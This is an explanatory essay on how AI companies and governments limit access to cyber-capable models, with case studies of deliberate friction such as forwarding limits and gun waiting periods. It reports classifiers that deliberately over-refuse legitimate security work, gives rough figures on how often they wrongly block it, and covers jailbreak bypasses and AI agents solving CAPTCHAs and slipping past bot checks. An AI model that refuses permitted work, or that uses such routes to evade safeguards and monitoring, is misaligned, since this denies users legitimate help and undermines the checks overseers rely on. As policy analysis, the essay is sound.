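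This sorts people by identity and purpose, which the old skill barrier could not do. That barrier never stopped talented criminals, but it did stop a hospital's only computer technician, who can now use a strong model after showing a passport. The new system is harder on a talented newcomer without an employer, who cannot get permission to write exploits at all. It also gives security companies that joined early an advantage over competitors that were still waiting.

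Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejected or how many approved users later misused a model, so there is no direct measure of what vetting prevents. Garrity's figures showed no surge through June in flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication. This is what we would expect if the restrictions were working, but also if attackers already had more flaws than they could use.

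### A weaker model for risky requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. They differ in their safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and the model's reply. If they detect a risky cybersecurity task, they block it, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request.

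Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories. The first includes writing ransomware and sabotaging a water supply, which Fable 5 should always refuse to do. The second includes writing exploits and carrying out test break-ins. Security professionals do both every day, but Fable 5 should refuse these requests too because the classifiers cannot distinguish people who have permission from those who don't. The third includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models could also find. Anthropic considers this work fairly safe and allows much of it, but blocks a large fraction as a precaution. The fourth includes fixing known flaws and reading security logs, which the classifiers should not block.

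Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the deliberate blocking of probably harmless requests a "safety margin." With this margin, someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will usually get only a harmless answer. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing this would frustrate users.

The published rate of wrongly refused work is about 5%, according to a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US. The practitioner attributes the figure to Anthropic but says tests at their own company found a significantly higher rate. Routine terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a published flaw, often trigger the classifiers. Both rates could be right if the 5% is an average over many kinds of work, because a security analyst may trigger blocks all day while a programmer who never mentions security seldom will.

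Even 5% can mean many mistakes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of every million requests are harmful and the classifiers catch 99 of them. If they also stop 5% of the rest, they block about 50,000 harmless requests, or roughly 500 for every harmful one they catch. No threshold can avoid this problem entirely while harmful requests are so rare and resemble ordinary work.

Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm from mistaken blocks, because the user normally still gets an answer. It also makes the control less effective against attackers, who lose only the additional capability of Fable 5. Opus 4.8, the older model, has its own safeguards but could already program well.

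Anthropic's billing rules are another sign of how often the classifiers are wrong. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model replies, but only in the categories where false alarms were rarest as of September 2026, which do not include cybersecurity.

The evidence that the safeguards stop dangerous requests comes mainly from people hired or invited to attack them. Anthropic reports that government agencies, outside companies and its own staff tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. This is good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to misuse than earlier models, but it does not show how many real attackers gave up or used something else.

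The safeguards are also designed to loosen as competing models improve. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but sees little point in blocking it from finding those they can. Its example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used program. A model that could be tricked into finding Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been very dangerous, but the same trick would matter little now that every security scanner looks for it.

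### Monitoring accounts

A company can also watch how customers use a model and close the accounts of those who misuse it. Fortune (2026) describes "probes" that examine activity inside Claude while it writes a reply and flag possible misuse. Monitoring over a longer period can catch a pattern that no single request reveals, such as someone breaking into one organisation after another.

The weakness of banning users is that some misuse has to happen first. Anthropic banned the person who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025, but that person had already targeted at least 17 organisations. The ban was still useful if the person would otherwise have targeted more.

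In the deterrence model, monitoring raises q, the chance of getting caught. The penalty F is small if an anonymous customer loses only an account. People banned from reporting flaws to curl, for example, opened new accounts. Vetting makes bans more effective because an approved user has given the company a real name or a registered business. There appear to be no published figures on how many banned users return.

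Privacy is the main obstacle. Businesses often pay for zero data retention, which means the AI company keeps none of their data and would have little to examine later. Anthropic therefore normally requires members of its verification program to let it retain data, and OpenAI has warned that its least restricted models may not be available to customers whose use it cannot see. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention, but Anthropic had not made it generally available when it published its October rules.

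### Nineteen days of export controls

The US government gained two ways to influence AI model releases in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which CyberScoop describes as scaled back. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

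Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access to that model returned the next day.

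The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it said the Commerce Department's own AI testers had also judged its safeguards to be extremely strong.

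The episode led to a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Defenders who had started using the models lost access to them for more than two weeks, although nobody appears to have estimated the harm this caused.

Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. It reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. That description is open to dispute because no law requires a company to apply for permission, as the executive order states. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight has a strong reason to ask first. Hollywood's Production Code was also voluntary, and studios obeyed it because they otherwise risked losing access to the best cinemas.

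The disagreement therefore depends on what the government would do if a company declined to cooperate, which no company has openly tested. The framework is voluntary if the government would let the release go ahead, but "licensing" is a fair description if it would impose export controls. An ordinary licence, however, has published conditions and usually a right of appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Anthropic, which has promised the government early access to its models, wants Congress or regulators to turn the arrangement into transparent rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

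Of these controls, only export controls let a government stop a model that a company has already released, and only if the company runs it on its own computers. But officials used that power in response to a bypass whose results weaker models could match, which suggests that they had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale that rates bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover.

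### Repair makes attacks less profitable

Florêncio and Herley's condition for a profitable mass attack was sv > c, where s is the share of targets on which the attack succeeds, v is the value of each success, and c is the cost per target. Access controls are meant to keep c from falling, while repair reduces s. The criminals NorForge observed spent about $50 per success. If repairs cut their success rate to a tenth, they would spend about $500 per success, even with the best AI model.

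Large companies are now fixing flaws in their software very quickly. Microsoft fixed 1,415 flaws in its October update, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. It also has paid engineers and can send updates directly to customers' computers. However, the number of fixes does not show how many flaws remain, and the update protects customers only once they install it.

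Much of the software that those customers depend on comes from volunteers, who have neither advantage. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of the ledger on 2 November. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the people who maintain the software, so only 4% of the total had a fix. Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment by publication.

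Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on the ledger's summary page, where it says maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that Anthropic includes every flaw with a released fix, whether or not the maintainer replied, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repair, because a patch protects users regardless of how the ledger labels it.

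The choice of measure affects the trend even more. VulnCheck found only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November and called the figures damning. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had recorded 421 patched flaws in September, so the increase by Anthropic's measure was 208.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws patched, by Anthropic's count | Entries marked "fixed" |
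|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 97 | – |
| Early September | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 |

The May figure comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which also gives 1,596 as the number of flaws reported by then. Maintainers patched about 21 flaws a week over the summer and about 25 a week in the autumn, but the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week over the whole period. At 25 a week, maintainers would need almost three and a half years to patch the 4,458 that remained in November, even if nobody reported any more.

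VulnCheck also took the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to about 1,650 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are therefore better evidence of careless record-keeping than of competition from outsiders. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, as KIberblick points out, and Anthropic sells the models, so each company has a commercial reason to prefer its own reading.

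### Why repair is slow

By November Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. The confirmed flaws include ones that had already been reported or that the maintainer did not consider worth fixing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is limited by how many findings people can check.

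The service announced there lets maintainers ask for scans and check the results themselves. This speeds up reporting by giving volunteers more of the checking. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, some without independent review. Of 34 reports that the curl project had published, for example, its team had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed nine. Other tools had already searched curl unusually thoroughly, so the rejection rate elsewhere is probably lower.

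Some of the backlog may therefore consist of reports that need no repair. The models also overstate the severity of flaws. According to figures that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Volunteers with limited time cannot easily tell which report to read first if nearly all of them are labelled urgent.

The ledger also shows AI-assisted repair at its slowest, because it leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products. In May, the initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. CyberScoop reports that customers of Claude Security, which uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, compared with 25 a week for the open-source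 flaws in the ledger. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, but organisations that fix their own code also do not have to persuade someone else to do it.

Money could narrow this gap. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects secure their code. Credits pay for AI to write patches, but a maintainer still has to check that a patch does not break the program for its users.

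Anthropic has also decided to give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. It has normally allowed 90 days, but *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others reported from January 2027. The company argues that flaws no longer stay secret, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure.

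That missing figure matters because publishing a flaw that attackers will soon find anyway warns users and pushes the maintainer to act. If attackers would not have found it, publishing it before a patch is ready shows them where to look, and they were exploiting the OpenEMR flaws within a day. Only 12% of reported flaws have been patched, so a shorter deadline could expose many that attackers can still exploit. Anthropic will allow more time for software that is hard to update and will try to include a patch with each report. It has also exempted findings that no person has reviewed.

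### How long access limits can hold

Vetting, classifiers and bans all depend on a company running the model, so they can delay attackers only until an open-weight model is about as capable as the company's. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured that delay by testing GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at the time. In cybersecurity it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February. In overall ability it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

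Z.ai's next model reduced the lag in at least one skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was higher than Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but GLM-5.3 came third behind those two on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so it may be weaker at the other steps of an attack.

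These lags allow a rough estimate of Mythos Preview's head start. If open-weight models trail the leading model by four to six months, one should catch up between August and October 2026. That may be too early, because Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the general trend. An open-weight model four months behind that trend would reach the same level around March 2027. The head start would then be between 4 and 11 months, and probably shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

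*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai at first restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, who evaluated it for two weeks before the company published the model's files. Baptista and Chen add that Z.ai had built in systems to screen requests and monitor use, which critics consider harder to enforce once others can download the model. Z.ai defends the release by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools too. The argument has some force, since vetting is most likely to delay access for these groups, and they have the largest backlog of flaws to repair.

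Some people still lack the hardware to run such a model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Even at half a byte each, they take up 160 gigabytes, while a high-end home graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory. The hardware requirement will discourage casual users more than organised criminals, who can afford larger machines.

Eleven months would be a useful head start for a company like Microsoft, which can fix more than 1,000 flaws in one month. It is much too short for the volunteers in Anthropic's ledger, who would need more than three years to catch up at their present rate. They could finish sooner if many of the reports turn out to be wrong or if AI does more of the patch testing.

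## Studies of obstacles added on purpose

Limits on access to AI models are too new for anyone to know how well attackers will adapt to them. For some older obstacles, researchers can compare what people did before and after the obstacle appeared, or in places with and without it.

### Computational postage

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making a sender's computer spend time solving a puzzle for every email. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Someone sending a few messages would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer sending millions would need a great many computers.

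Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spam. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. A spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run, and its owner might want another $1 in profit. Advertisers could afford 0.1 cents per email, so spam would stay worthwhile unless each computer was limited to 2,000 emails a day. To impose that limit, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to solve.

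Many spammers, however, used computers they had hijacked with viruses. If they controlled a million of these, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each computer to 250 emails a day, so the puzzle would have to take almost six minutes to solve.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more. The puzzles would have left between 0.62% and 1.56% of customers unable to send all their email that day. Hourly counts showed that the puzzles would have delayed 5% to 13% of customers, because many people switch on a computer and send everything at once.

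The puzzle is meant to raise C, the cost of an attempt in the economic model. An honest sender has to solve it on their own computer, but a spammer can use hijacked computers that belong to other people. According to the technology site CircleID, Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

This was a calculation, not a trial, so it can't show how spammers would have adapted. CircleID also describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine puzzles with a record of each computer's past behaviour. A computer that has just started sending email is at least 95% likely to be sending spam, so past behaviour is a good way to sort senders. As with arXiv's endorsements, the burden would fall on newcomers.

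### Limits on forwarding

In 2018 WhatsApp began to limit how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, after false rumours on the app had led to mob killings in India. By early 2019 the limit was five chats for users everywhere. In April 2020 WhatsApp cut the limit to one chat for any message that people had already forwarded at least five times.

WhatsApp (2020) reported that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports that, according to the company, highly forwarded messages fell 70% within about two weeks of the stricter limit.

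Both are before-and-after comparisons by the company itself, with no comparison group of users without a limit. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it can't tell how many of the missing ones were false rumours rather than jokes or useful advice. NDTV points out that users can still copy a text and paste it into as many chats as they like. A pasted copy looks like a new message, so the 70% figure probably overstates the drop in how widely messages spread. No later figure appears to be public.

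*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) independently tested WhatsApp's forwarding limit of five, using a model of how diseases spread and data from WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Indonesia. It found that the limit could considerably delay a message but not stop a highly viral one from spreading through public groups.

Suppose, for example, that every chat has 20 readers, and that one reader in 20 forwards a message to as many new chats as the limit allows. On average, each reader then leads to 20 new readers under a limit of 20 chats, five under a limit of five, and one under a limit of one. The message reaches a million people in five rounds of forwarding with a limit of 20 and in nine rounds with a limit of five. With a limit of one, each round brings no more new readers than the last. A duller message, which only one reader in 200 forwards, spreads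 under a limit of 20 but dies out under a limit of five. The most damaging rumours are probably closer to the first message.

### Friction as a law

WhatsApp chose its own limits. Any US law requiring such limits would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that such a law could comply, provided it applies regardless of a message's content.

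American courts have long let governments regulate when, where and how people speak. A city can ban megaphones in the middle of the night or require a permit for a march. Judges apply "intermediate scrutiny" to such rules, which must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and must leave people other ways to communicate. A rule aimed at particular content usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Frischmann and Benesch would apply intermediate scrutiny to many kinds of online friction, such as a delay before a post appears or a question that checks whether users understand what they are agreeing to.

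A neutral rule has the advantage that no official decides what is true. But it slows a flood warning as much as a false rumour, and a legislature that limits forwarding because it dislikes certain stories may not have a neutral purpose. Frischmann and Benesch think courts have struck down so many rules about speech that people hesitate to propose new ones. They also concede that two of their examples would probably fail intermediate scrutiny.

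Britain's newspaper stamp duty was formally neutral but hurt cheap radical papers most, which is a good reason for caution about adding obstacles. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court recalled that history when it struck down a Louisiana tax on newspapers with large circulations. A forwarding limit is easier to defend than a tax because it requires the same small effort from rich and poor. But it must also leave people other ways to communicate. The ability to copy and paste messages makes the limit more likely to meet that constitutional requirement, and also makes it easy to get round.

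### The ingredients of methamphetamine

In mid-1995 the US government shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals for the country's illegal methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects of the shutdowns in *The War on Drugs*.

| Measure | First effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
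| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Down 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. The timing is strong evidence that the shutdown caused the change in the market. Producers evidently found other sources of the ingredients, but the temporary halving of hospital admissions still spared many people serious harm.

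From 2004, states and then the federal government limited sales of cold medicines that people can turn into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that acted at different times and estimated that the limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter rule that required a prescription. The rule also reduced the number of small laboratories, but they found no evidence that it affected the price of methamphetamine. They suggest that production may have moved out of state.

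National figures fit that explanation. *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder* reports that use fell for a few years after the sales limits but almost tripled between 2010 and 2018. *Narcotics Anonymous members in recovery from methamphetamine use disorder* describes large illegal imports from Mexico after the limits. Closing home laboratories was still worthwhile, because they catch fire and poison the people who live in them, but it did not keep the drug from users for long. Midgette and Reuter (2024) add that producers of synthetic drugs can choose from many substitute ingredients, which makes this kind of control harder.

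### Signatures on telephone calls

Cheap internet calling let robocallers dial millions of people and display false numbers. The TRACED Act of 2019 required American phone companies to authenticate calls. The caller's company attaches a digital signature, recording how sure it is that the caller may use the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. Large companies had to start by 30 June 2021, and many smaller ones got more time.

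The two main measures have moved in opposite directions since then. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell by about two-thirds, from 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024. But YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimates that the number of robocalls Americans received rose from 50.5 billion in 2021 to 52.8 billion in 2024.

Both measures could be accurate. YouMail's total includes appointment reminders and other calls that people want, so unwanted calls may have fallen while the total rose. Phone companies also began to block or label suspicious calls more often, and some people may have given up complaining. Neither measure separates the effect of signatures from these other changes, and there was no comparable group of Americans whose calls went unsigned.

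Robocallers could adapt easily, because a signature only confirms that the caller is allowed to use the number. They can rent real numbers or send calls over older networks that drop the signature. Some fraud probably also moved to text messages. Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, more than five times the 2020 amount, though text scams might have grown anyway.

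Cutting off one large operation had a much clearer effect. The operation had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021, many of them about car warranties. In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission ordered phone companies to stop carrying its calls, and later reported that car warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%. YouMail's total still rose from 50.3 billion in 2022 to 55 billion in 2023, so other callers more than made up for the drop.

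### A few days' wait for a handgun

Some American states make a buyer wait, typically for two to seven days, between paying for a handgun and collecting it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compares states that changed these laws between 1970 and 2014 with states that did not, and estimates that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%.

States choose when to pass such laws, so something else could have changed at the same time. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed new waits on 19 states between 1994 and 1998, and again found a 17% reduction. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that few people switched weapons. But the Brady Act also required background checks, so they had to use statistics to separate the effect of the checks from that of the wait.

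Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, used a similar method and found no significant change in homicides. They doubt that a delay at a gun shop would have much effect, because most criminals say they get guns by theft, from family and friends, or in private sales. An earlier study of the Brady Act also found no significant effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues attribute that result partly to how the study classified states, and they classify 16 states differently. Their classification may well be more accurate, but a result that depends on so many such decisions is fragile.

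*Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, by Koenig and Schindler, covers six months in 2012 and 2013 when demand for guns surged across the country. Handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, by Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), uses six decades of data on deaths by county. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarises another county-level study, by Arnold and Priestley.

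| Study | Years | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | 7–11% lower | Gun homicides 17% lower |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | 2–5% lower | No significant change |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | About 5% lower | – |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | 12% lower | – |
| Koenig and Schindler | 2012–13 | – | All homicides 2% lower |

Koenig and Schindler's 2% covers only one surge in demand, so it doesn't contradict the 17%. They found that the difference came mainly from fewer impulsive assaults.

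The studies agree more about suicide, and there is good reason to expect an effect. Edwards and colleagues cite research showing that some people attempt suicide within hours of first thinking of it, and that most people who survive a nearly fatal attempt later die of something else. A wait to buy a gun can therefore outlast the crisis, although it doesn't help someone who already owns one.

The larger estimates of the effect on suicide deserve caution. Luca and colleagues' suicide result does not hold up when they allow each state its own trend. Hadah and colleagues found that repealing a waiting period raised gun suicides by 4.5% but suicides by other methods by 12.6%, which a delay in buying guns cannot easily explain. They also report a fall of 14.4 gun suicides per 100,000 among white people but 0.92 in the whole population. White people make up most of the population, so the two figures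 cannot both be right if they were calculated in the same way.

Arnold and Priestley also found displacement. Waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one, presumably because people who lived closer could drive across the border. They conclude that a regional or national rule would save more lives.

The final edition of RAND's ten-year review of American gun policy (RAND, 2026) covers 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides. This is odd because a waiting period should prevent homicides mainly by keeping guns out of people's hands. It is fairly well established that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by a few percent. They may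 also reduce homicides by 17%, but this is much less certain.

Courts may stop states from keeping these waits. Snell & Wilmer's *Tenth Circuit Strikes Down New Mexico’s Seven-Day Firearm Waiting Period* (2025) describes an appeals court ruling that New Mexico's wait probably violates the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. In February the *Ortega Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) stopped the state from enforcing the wait against the two people who had sued. In November NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, reported that the state's attorney general had agreed to an injunction in a separate case.

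### Who adapts

Added obstacles should deter impulsive people more than determined ones, and the gun studies support this. All four studies that measured gun suicides found that waiting periods reduced them. The effect of waiting periods on homicide is disputed, and many killers get their guns without having to wait.

It is less clear that friction works well on conduct that depends on high volume. It worked on WhatsApp, where millions of people each forwarded a few messages and few cared enough to get round the limit by copying and pasting. Spammers and robocallers work at high volume for a living. They can spread the cost of getting round an obstacle over millions of messages or calls, which makes it more worthwhile for them to adapt.

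Practice may matter as much as determination. A methamphetamine producer or a robocaller faces the same obstacle every week, and can learn from each failure and copy others who have found a way round it. Someone in a suicidal crisis usually meets the waiting period once and has had no reason to prepare. This would explain why the effect of the precursor shutdown wore off within 18 months, while the gun studies still show an effect averaged over decades. Grok's most persistent users, who found ways round its block, fit the same pattern.

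Having few suppliers made the first effect larger in these cases. The government could disrupt a national drug market by closing two companies, and regulators nearly ended one type of robocall by cutting off a single operation. WhatsApp could change the rules for all its users at once because it runs the whole service. But the methamphetamine market recovered, so it also matters how easily new suppliers can replace the old ones. That is a concern for DNA screening too, because so many companies supply DNA.

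Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a random sample. They also measure different things, over periods ranging from two weeks for WhatsApp's stricter limit to six decades for the longest gun study.

### Obstacles that an AI agent can clear

All of these obstacles predate AI agents that can do tasks on a computer. An agent changes little about computational postage, because computers already solve the puzzles. It could easily get around WhatsApp's forwarding limit by pasting the same text into 100 chats while its user did something else, unless WhatsApp noticed the automation and closed the account. It could look for substitute chemicals or rent phone numbers, but it could not appear in person at a pharmacy counter.

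Many websites try to keep software out with CAPTCHAs, tests that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines. They have been cheap to beat since at least 2010, when businesses that paid people to solve them charged about $1 per thousand. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, reported that people took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got 50–84% of it right, while software in earlier studies took under a second and was almost always right. The next year, researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved all the image puzzles they tried from Google's reCAPTCHA v2.

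Those were specialised programs. General-purpose agents were less reliable when the company Roundtable tested three of them on reCAPTCHA v2 in late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. These models are about a year old, and even a 28% success rate is enough for someone who can keep trying. An AI company can also choose not to let its agent attempt CAPTCHAs, though this restricts only people who use that agent. OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, asked its user to take over when it met one.

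Websites increasingly use checks that visitors do not see, such as looking for thousands of requests from the same network. These checks can catch bulk activity but are much less likely to catch one agent working slowly in its owner's browser, because its activity looks a lot like the owner's.

Proof of identity is harder for an agent to supply, but a photograph of a document is weak proof. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that an online service was selling pictures of fake identity documents for $15, and that one had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's check. A passport's chip is much harder to forge because it carries the issuing government's digital signature. Some researchers have proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are real and aren't using a duplicate account, without revealing their names.

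A genuine credential can limit how many accounts one person opens, but it does not prove that a person is doing the work, because its owner can lend it to an AI agent. If websites asked for identity documents instead, people who post under pseudonyms would depend on every site to keep those documents safe. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had probably obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from one of its contractors.

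An agent can do less about a waiting period than about any other obstacle. It can fill in a form in seconds, but it can't shorten a three-day wait. Whether the wait still restrains an impulse depends on what happens when it ends. A gun buyer has to go back to the shop, which means deciding again. If a website only required users to wait a day and click again, an agent could click for them, and they might never reconsider.
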